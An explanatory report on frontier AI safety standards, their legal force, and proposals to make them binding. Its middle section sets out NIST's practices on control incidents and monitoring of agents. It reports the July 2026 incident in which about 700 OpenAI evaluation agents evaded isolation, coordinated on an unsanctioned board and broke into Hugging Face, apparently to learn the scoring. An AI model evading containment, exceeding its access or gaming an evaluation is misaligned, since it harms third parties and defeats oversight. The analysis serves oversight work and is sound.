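# Technical standards for frontier AI safety and their effects on liability and competition

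## What technical standards are and how they acquire legal force

A technical standard is a published specification of requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Engineers have written standards for screw threads and boilers for more than a century, and standards bodies started writing them for artificial intelligence in the last decade. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract gives it force. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to give legal force to standards for AI, including frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each law sets its own threshold for which models it covers. The benefits to a developer of following a standard, and the risks of ignoring it, depend on what the standard requires and which legal rule refers to it.

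### The bodies and how they decide

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, mostly issues guidance rather than standards. According to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Congress, presidential executive orders and the needs of industry drive its AI work. Its best-known AI text is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST publishes a draft of such a text, collects public comments and settles the wording itself, without a vote.

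Under its Zero Drafts pilot, NIST seeks to turn its work into formal standards by preparing as thorough a draft as it can with public input and submitting it to private-sector standards organisations as a proposal. Dunietz explains in a presentation on the pilot that NIST picks a topic, releases a concept note or outline, then a draft, and submits the text only at an advanced stage. The pilot's first document, a set of templates for public documentation of AI, appeared in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

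The part of NIST closest to frontier AI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI and is now CAISSI, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, making voluntary agreements with developers, and helping industry develop voluntary standards, but not imposing standards.

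The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. They share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member, runs the committee's secretariat and counts 35 national bodies as participants and another 65 as observers. JTC 1 set up its AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017, and ISO lists ANSI as the subcommittee's secretariat too. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

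According to ISO, a proposal for a standard first goes to the committee's participating members for a three-month vote, where it needs a simple majority and at least five members willing to nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text until its experts agree. They act in their own name, not as national delegates. The parent committee comments and votes on the result, sometimes over several rounds. All national members then vote on the draft standard for three months, with comments, and on the final text for two months, with only a yes or no. To pass either ballot, the text needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

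EU law recognises three European standards organisations. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) divides them by field: CEN for most sectors, CENELEC for electrotechnology, and ETSI for telecommunications and information technology. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in the committee's plenary in Stavanger in May 2025. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts as European standards, and it writes its own where the international ones do not fit EU law.

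Much of JTC 21's work starts with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A standard developed in response to such a request, to support an EU law, is called a harmonised standard. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft the standards. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it against the law and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

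The internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) require a twelve-week public enquiry, which includes a vote, followed by an eight-week formal vote. In CEN, a standard passes if 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries voting in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes. For work that the Commission has requested, officials count the ballots twice, once for all members and once for only the national bodies of the European Economic Area (EEA). Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the EEA count prevails when the two disagree, so members outside the EEA, such as the British one, can vote on a standard for EU law but cannot pass or block it against the EEA bodies. Once a standard is approved, the members bound by it must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national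 standard that conflicts with it.

### Four things a standard can specify

The word "standard" covers texts that do very different jobs, and a good deal of confusion about AI standards comes from treating them alike.

Some standards define vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines AI concepts and terms but sets no requirements for how systems behave. Thirty-five countries voted on its draft, according to the SC 42 chair in an interview with ANSI (2022). A shared vocabulary matters because a contract or a test report is hard to enforce when the parties mean different things by "AI system".

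Some standards describe a management system, which is how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard of this kind for AI. A company can meet such a standard and still release a model that outsiders think dangerous, provided it followed its own procedures when it made that decision.

A test method is a way of measuring something. A recent example, written as guidance, is NIST's draft AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft offers a four-stage method for each organisation to build its own evaluation and deliberately avoids a single test. As a result, two developers who both follow the method may get results that can't be compared. Even a uniform test would only produce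 a score, and someone would still have to decide which score is good enough.

A performance limit sets how safe a product must be. Toy standards, for example, cap the amount of lead that a material may release. A hypothetical limit for frontier AI might require that a model, with its safeguards running, give usable help on no more than one in 10,000 attempts from a fixed set of requests for help with a chemical weapon. Applying this limit requires defined terms and a test method, but only the number determines how much safety is enough. Without a number, the developer decides, or a regulator or jury does so after the fact.

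Limits of this sort are hard to find in the AI catalogue. Portail Qualité lists the major SC 42 and JTC 21 texts, and several titles include "evaluation methods", "performance measurement" or "guidance", but none mentions a maximum level of risk. The listed titles mainly concern process and measurement, though they are weak evidence because a limit could appear in the body of a document.

### Checking that a standard is met

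Conformity assessment means checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The firm may do this itself or use an outside body. If an outside body confirms in writing that the standard is met, the firm has a certification. Accreditation is confirmation that the certifier is competent to audit, and each EU country has one body that grants it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. SC 42 is still working on guidance for schemes that would assess AI systems themselves. A certificate covers only what the underlying standard covers, so a management system certificate is evidence about the company's procedures and only very indirect evidence about its model.

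### Five routes from voluntary text to legal force

A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by ordering firms to follow it. Colorado's original AI Act came close, by requiring businesses that deploy certain AI systems to run a risk programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A state working group later proposed dropping those references. More commonly, the law lets firms choose whether to follow a standard but attaches consequences to that choice.

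The lightest way for the law to give standards force is to require disclosure. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer may therefore use standards very little, as long as it says so. The standard gains force indirectly, because regulators, customers and plaintiffs can later hold a published claim against the firm.

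The EU's presumption of conformity goes much further. Anyone who follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and the authorities must prove otherwise. For instance, if a company selling recruitment software followed a cited standard on logging, the regulator would have to show that its logs fall short of the AI Act. The presumption is older than AI law; the recitals of the EU's standardisation regulation (European Union, 2012) already describe it for products in general. The recitals also call for legal requirements to be worded precisely, so that standards bodies do not misread them.

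The harmonised standards now being developed under the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not general-purpose models as such. Providers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, have a voluntary Code of Practice instead, but the European Commission says explicitly that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity.

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a developer that the state accuses of a violation can raise the defence that it complied with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The developer has to prove this affirmative defence, whereas the European presumption puts the burden of proof on the other side. The difference matters most when the standard is vague, because a firm in Texas would have to persuade a court that it complied with a framework of broad recommendations.

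Courts can also give weight to a standard that no statute mentions. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a plaintiff injured by an AI product could point to a recognised testing practice that the developer skipped. Fryc claims that American courts already use NIST's framework to define the standard of care. But the decisions cited for the general rule, one from 2000 about a school district and one from 2012 about a cruise line, show only that courts admit industry standards as evidence, sometimes as strong evidence. They make it likely that courts will treat AI standards the same way.

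Finally, a contract can make a standard binding without any prior legislation or court ruling. A bank can require its AI supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a government department can write the same condition into a tender, and an insurer can make it a term of cover. A supplier that lets the certificate lapse may then be in breach of contract or uninsured, regardless of what AI statutes require. The buyer or insurer decides which standard applies, and a small supplier may have little choice but to accept it.

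### The time a standard takes

All five routes require a suitable standard, and in Europe producing one takes years. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation regulation found an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) repeated that figure after members of the European Parliament had heard a figure of eight years. It puts drafting alone at 3.1 years for standards that originate in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO and IEC work. The period between publication and citation took another 1.2 years, of which CEN-CENELEC attributes 0.9 to the Commission. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed rules meant to cut the average from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree.

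CEN and CENELEC have given AI special treatment, with modest results so far. JTC 21 started work in 2021, and its first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in 2026. In October 2025 the two organisations resorted to what *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the formal vote. Ordinarily, a committee may skip that vote only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the exception, comments are held for the next edition. Dropping an eight-week ballot saves little time in a process that takes three years or more. Most of that time goes into getting experts to agree, which is the problem the small drafting group addresses.

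Developers replace frontier models within months. If a six-year procedure began in response to one model's weaknesses, the standard would appear several model generations later, and CEN and CENELEC's rules then allow up to five years before a review. This delay affects the four kinds of standard differently. Rules on who signs off a release can remain useful as models change, because they don't depend on what a model can do. A test for dangerous abilities becomes outdated once models pass it easily or learn to detect that they are being tested, and so does any numerical limit based on that test. Slow procedures therefore favour management-system standards, which don't specify how safe a frontier model has to be.

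## NIST guidance for frontier developers and proposals to make it binding

NIST does not put its guidance to a vote, so it can publish much faster than ISO or CEN-CENELEC. In October 2026 it issued practices for AI agents that act outside their instructions, three months after a serious incident of that kind. But its guidance for AI developers sets no limits on risk. It describes what a careful organisation does, and each organisation decides how much risk is too much.

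### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system for those risks. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, which can include not releasing the system.

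The framework's closest equivalent to a safety limit is an item under Measure, which says the organisation should show that a system's remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance. But under Map the organisation sets that tolerance itself, and NIST states that the framework does not prescribe one. Suppose a developer accepts a one-in-ten chance that its model will help someone attack a power grid. It could record that figure, measure the model against it and satisfy both items. NIST also advises organisations to stop development where catastrophic risks are present, but the framework provides no test for whether such risks are present.

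NIST did not set a numerical risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework because no single tolerance would suit everyone the framework covers. It wrote the framework for anyone who builds or uses AI, from a hospital with a triage tool to a bank that scores loan applications.

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. One is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and check them when deciding whether to deploy. The profile sets no thresholds of its own, so two developers can follow it with very different ones. It also has no separate tier for frontier models, and the same list covers a small firm's image generator and the most capable model on the market. The lack of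 set thresholds can also matter in court because of the Texas defence.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST's guidance came much closer to the daily work of frontier developers on 16 October 2026, when it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA gathers signals intelligence and protects classified government systems, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own towards a goal, for instance by running code or sending messages. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists joint guidance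 from April 2026 on adopting agentic AI services, although lawyers writing in the National Law Review call the October document the first government effort on the risks of agents.

The central term is "control incident", which occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policies can be implicit, and no one outside the company has to be harmed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the three agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

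A near-miss is an occurrence that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find an open internet connection that its operator had overlooked, and an engineer might close it before the agent used it.

US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. NIST, NSA and CISA say that an AI system is the target of a cybersecurity incident and the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that was supposed to compare suppliers' prices and instead places and pays for an order may cause a control incident without breaching computer security. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers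 produced by training that make up the model, causes a cybersecurity incident without any agent misbehaving.

Conventional security teams look for intruders and tend to trust the software their own company has chosen to run. Under the new definition, they would treat that software as a possible threat.

### The ten practices

The first practice in the prepare stage covers technical controls. Developers should give agents only the access that a task requires, restrict their connections to the network and to one another, and build ways to stop them quickly. The agencies advise developers to design these controls expecting that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The second practice covers the organisation. Developers should score incidents by severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and use independent auditors. They should also assess the risks before a training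 run, evaluation or deployment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, each of these activities should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

To detect incidents, developers should monitor for unexpected activity (practice three) and make sure the monitors work (practice four). Monitoring should cover the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. The National Law Review summary adds that agents should have no access to the monitoring processes or the logs, and that developers should attack their own monitors to find gaps.

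The respond stage begins with practice five, under which a developer preserves model weights, logs and rejected actions as evidence. The developer has humans verify the key facts and cross-checks them with models from a different family, so that a model isn't used to investigate others in its own family. Practice six is to shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials that the agents obtained.

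The seventh practice, the only one for recovery, is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The developer rebuilds from copies it knows to be clean, checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and records what risk it has accepted. Incidents during training need extra care because the model learns from what happens to it. A poorly designed repair could reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect later, so the agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both.

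The report stage has three practices. Practice eight is to notify and help affected parties, including those whose systems the agents only passed through to reach another target. Under practice nine, developers meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Practice ten is to inform the public.

These practices are more concrete than the 2023 framework. An auditor could check whether a company's agents can alter their own logs, while most items under the framework's Govern function are harder to check. However, the practices do not limit what a model may be able to do or how often its controls may fail.

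### The Hugging Face breach as a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

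This would almost certainly count as a control incident, because the agencies ask whether anyone directed the agent to take the particular action. OpenAI had told the agents to do well in a test, and they were trying to, but that instruction did not direct them to break into another company. For Hugging Face, the same event was an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

Several of the practices address what went wrong. The first includes limiting communication between agents to the intended channels, which is meant to prevent things like the message board with 70,000 unsanctioned items. It also covers the agents' access to outside networks. The third practice, on monitoring, is relevant to the week that passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. The advice to pause similar agents matters when hundreds of them take part. Under the eighth practice, OpenAI would have notified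 Hugging Face, but a developer can't report an incident until it has detected it.

The wording gives developers considerable discretion, however. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both limiting agents' communication and keeping a strict list of approved network connections only "where possible". They don't explain whether that means technically possible or possible at a reasonable cost. A developer whose evaluation needs agents to cooperate, or whose engineers would lose a month rebuilding the test environment, could decide that isolation was not possible and still claim to follow the practice. The next sentence of the guidance says that any network access a task requires should go through a monitored gateway. It has no such qualifier, so an auditor could hold a company to it.

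The word "significant" also leaves developers room to judge whether an event counts as a control incident at all. If the 1,200 agents had filled their message board but attacked nobody, a cautious developer would call that a control incident, since the agents had defeated a measure meant to isolate them. Another might call it a near-miss or a curiosity. The agencies recommend that each developer establish its own severity scores, list common scores as future work, and note that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. A developer that scores an event low may therefore have fewer practices to follow, and outsiders may never hear of the event.

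The later practices have similar qualifiers. The Vanguard USA quotes the advice to share details with the public "where appropriate" and "as early as feasible". The loosest condition is that leadership be satisfied with the risk, because executives who misjudge a danger in good faith still meet it. Some of this looseness is hard to avoid in guidance for a field that changes monthly, and the text is voluntary, but the looseness becomes a problem if someone gives the text legal weight. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct in litigation.

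TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, argues that the NIST document offers less to victims than to developers. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total above 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

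Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, and the higher total is the author's own count. The criticism also overlooks the practices on notification and inbound reports, which are meant to benefit outsiders. But it is correct that the document contains little on how a company like Hugging Face can protect itself, and the 84 days suggest that "as early as feasible" could be interpreted loosely.

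### The plan to revise SP 800-61

Guidance for everyone else should come from a revision of Special Publication 800-61, NIST's core text on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) shows that the plan gave NIST the lead in working on this with industry. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, which it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

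MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision of SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm, including harm from a system that nobody has hacked. Part B would extend some of the thinking behind the October practices to all organisations, because the current SP 800-61 is meant for every organisation's incident-response team. NIST may also update its guidance on logs.

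ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes two of the problems raised at the workshop that rewording the guidance won't fix. Responders usually contain an attack by disconnecting the infected computer, but an agent may be active in many connected services at once. Investigators also like to reproduce an incident, but an AI system may behave differently the second time. Participants wanted contracts to specify when a vendor must notify its customers, which would bind vendors without a new law.

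NIST has set no deadlines for this work. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates the second revision of 800-61 to 2012 and the third to 2025. Another thirteen-year gap is unlikely given the political pressure, but NIST's speed evidently varies a great deal between publications.

### A federal test with a secret threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, but participation is voluntary.

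The White House finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August. It was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and officials did not indicate when they might release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model on 9 October.

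There are reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train a model to score well on a published test, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might interest attackers. These reasons apply more to the test questions than to the definition of a covered model or the rules of the procedure. But competitors cannot design to a classified threshold, insurers cannot write it into a policy, and an injured person can hardly cite it in court.

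Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. The claim is hard to assess because ARI names no model that officials have held back, and the secrecy also makes it hard to refute.

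### Proposals for binding standards

ARI proposes binding federal minimum standards. The Federation of American Scientists has the narrower aim of repairing the executive order. OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluation before release in a blueprint published in June 2026. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

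| Scheme | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 today | The NSA's director, in classified form | The NSA's director | No penalty; the government asks for early access to models above the threshold |
| Changes sought by the Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies; NIST publishes the criteria for trusted partners | Federally funded research centres, with the final decision left to agencies | No new penalty |
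| OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan reads it | Largely open; CAISSI develops the methods with developers | CAISSI before release, private auditors every year | CAISSI cannot block release; the developer may be liable for severe harm |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private firms | Penalties, and temporary halt orders in an emergency |

The Federation's main complaint about the order is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation, proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work for government sponsors. They do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have cleared staff and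 secure buildings. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. These changes would make the measurements more credible, but a developer could still decline to take part.

OpenAI's blueprint would remove that choice, but Khan finds the new obligation weaker than it looks. CAISSI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release but could not stop the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model with the evaluation unfinished. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, to put pressure on developers, but it treats liability as a single principle and never defines "severe risk". Khan notes that Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

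ARI goes furthest on content. Its rules would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each such developer would publish a frontier AI framework covering five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
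- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

Each developer would define its own thresholds in its framework as model behaviour or test results. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for all frameworks and raise them regularly.

Examiners would then assess separately whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private firms help with the first assessment once enough of them exist, but the government would always make the second. This separation addresses a weakness Khan sees in OpenAI's plan. Under that plan, the yearly audit tests a developer against its own rules, so a company with lax rules could pass every year.

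In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development or use, or order its recall. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Compliance with the federal standards would give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability. Developers would pay for examinations and still be exposed to lawsuits, so the terms are less favourable to them than those Texas offers.

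Even ARI's plan doesn't specify a limit. It sets out how the regulator would choose the minimum, and leaves the size of the penalties to Congress.

### Capacity, authority and timing

Khan argues that a mandatory evaluation is binding only to the extent that CAISSI has the staff and tools to carry it out. ARI accepts the problem but replies that its rules would cover only a handful of companies, and that Congress should provide dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps through a national laboratory. If the number of developers and models grew, ARI expects that the government would run short of examiners' time rather than competence, and that private firms could then do some of the work. The Federation proposes using existing research centres. Khan also suggests that, with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment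 by a new private industry.

These replies are reasonable, but each assumes money that Congress has not yet provided. It matters more who bears the consequences when the evaluators fall behind. Under OpenAI's blueprint the public does, because the model is released regardless. ARI would shift more of them to the developer, proposing that development or deployment should stop until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. That rule would give developers a good reason to lobby for a well-staffed regulator, and a stronger one than they would have under OpenAI's blueprint.

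Another worry is that enforcement powers would undermine NIST's voluntary work with developers. Companies give CAISSI access to unreleased models by agreement, and they may be less open with an agency that can punish them. The proposals mostly avoid this problem by leaving enforcement to other bodies. ARI would have CAISSI supply technical analysis while a regulator makes the rules and imposes the penalties. Liu would have NIST write criteria and leave the decisions to other agencies. The separation could still be incomplete, since ARI suggests NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce, as a possible home for the regulator. Developers might then reasonably assume that what they show CAISSI will soon reach the regulator.

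The opposite danger is that the companies write the rules. NIST consults them closely, and members of its AI consortium commented on the October practices before publication. This is mostly a strength when the advice is voluntary, because developers know the most about their own systems. But Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. For binding rules, she points to the protection of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for a change. These steps take time, so a binding version of the October practices would probably not have appeared within three months of the breach.

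The objection that rules would be premature is the hardest to answer. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and Khan notes that these are two of the four areas at the core of OpenAI's plan. She is especially worried that if Congress preempted state laws immediately and CAISI needed years to develop its methods, there would be no working rules in the meantime.

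ARI's plan largely avoids that gap. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, so state law would stay in force until such a rule replaced it. The plan also ties its standards to capabilities that models have already shown, and it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

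ARI's rising floor is harder to reconcile with the state of the science. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the margin of safety stayed at least as high as the previous cycle had set it. To apply that rule, the regulator would have to measure the margin, which it might manage for some cyber abilities, where tests exist. For loss of control, an early requirement that turned out to be useless could be very hard to remove, because nobody could show that safety would be no worse without it.

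## ISO and IEC standards applied to frontier developers

A developer can seek outside certification of its AI governance under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. ISO and IEC also publish risk standards, with more detail on how to estimate harm and decide whether to accept it. A developer that followed all of these standards would still have to choose for itself how dangerous a model it is willing to release.

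### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from SC 42, on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). It covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services (Standards Australia, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2023), so a frontier developer and a dental practice with a booking chatbot would work from the same text.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a summary by the vendor The Art of Service, an organisation must define its role in relation to AI, adopt an AI policy and set criteria for AI risk. It must then assess its risks, decide how to treat them, and carry out an impact assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments. The organisation must also conduct internal audits and management reviews, and correct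 the faults it finds.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a measure for dealing with a risk, such as a channel through which employees can raise concerns about AI. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes controls on policies, the division of responsibilities, impact assessments, and resources such as data, computing power and staff. Nine more concern the life cycle of an AI system. Mohandas, writing for Women in CyberSecurity, describes all 38 as controls that organisations "may implement". According to IAPP, an organisation must justify including or excluding a control, so it can leave one out if it documents the reason. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

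### What the certificates cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certifies the developer's management system, not the model. If a developer's policy says that the head of safety must review a biological-weapons test before each release, the auditor can check that the test report and the signature exist, but the standard sets no threshold for the test results.

Although ISO/IEC 42006 now covers the auditors themselves, DQS, a certification body, concedes that the accreditation arrangements for ISO/IEC 42001 are still under construction.

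Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had received its certificate from Schellman, an accredited certifier. The company called the certificate "independent validation" of its comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and hoped it would assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system", and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope. Neither shows whether the auditor looked at decisions to train or release new models.

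Other companies state a narrower scope. Google's certificate lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, but not Google DeepMind, which develops the underlying models. Manfra (2024), who heads risk and compliance at Google Cloud, said the certificate demonstrates the company's commitment. Microsoft's certificate covers 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit, like the previous one, found no non-conformities. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds a certificate for four services, including the Bedrock platform for building AI applications, and passed a follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings. AWS tells customers that this gives them further assurance about its responsible AI practices.

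Public sources disagree about whether OpenAI has ISO/IEC 42001 certification. EFROS, a site that assesses software vendors, reported no certificate as of May 2026, while *OpenAI*, a page on the anonymous tracker StackPosture, recorded one on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June. Both could be right if OpenAI received the certificate in between. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the audits of its products. That omission isn't conclusive, because the list also leaves out ISO 27017 and 27018, two cloud-computing standards for which OpenAI claims certification on its *Trust Portal*.

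### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, and other standards explain how to do one. ISO 31000 describes a process for managing any kind of risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that process to AI. IEC 31010 catalogues assessment techniques. ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises standards writers on how to address safety. Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led two studies of how these documents relate to frontier developers' practices, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

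ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The possibility that a developer launches its model two months late and loses customers to a rival is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51, because nobody would be hurt.

The choice of definition also affects what counts as treating a risk. Under ISO 31000, a developer may treat a risk by transferring it, for example by buying insurance against lawsuits. The insurance protects the developer's finances but does not make potential victims safer. The 2026 study therefore excludes risk transfer from mitigation and gives Guide 51 priority on questions of content. The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for the AI Act partly because the standard focuses on the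 organisation's objectives.

### A release decision, step by step

A hypothetical developer has finished training a model with extensive knowledge of biology and must decide whether the model would help too much with biological weapons to be released. The figures below are invented.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to assign roles and adopt a policy. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management ultimately responsible for managing risk and assign a separate body to oversee how managers do this. The chief executive might therefore decide whether to release a model, and a board committee might review how managers handled its risks.

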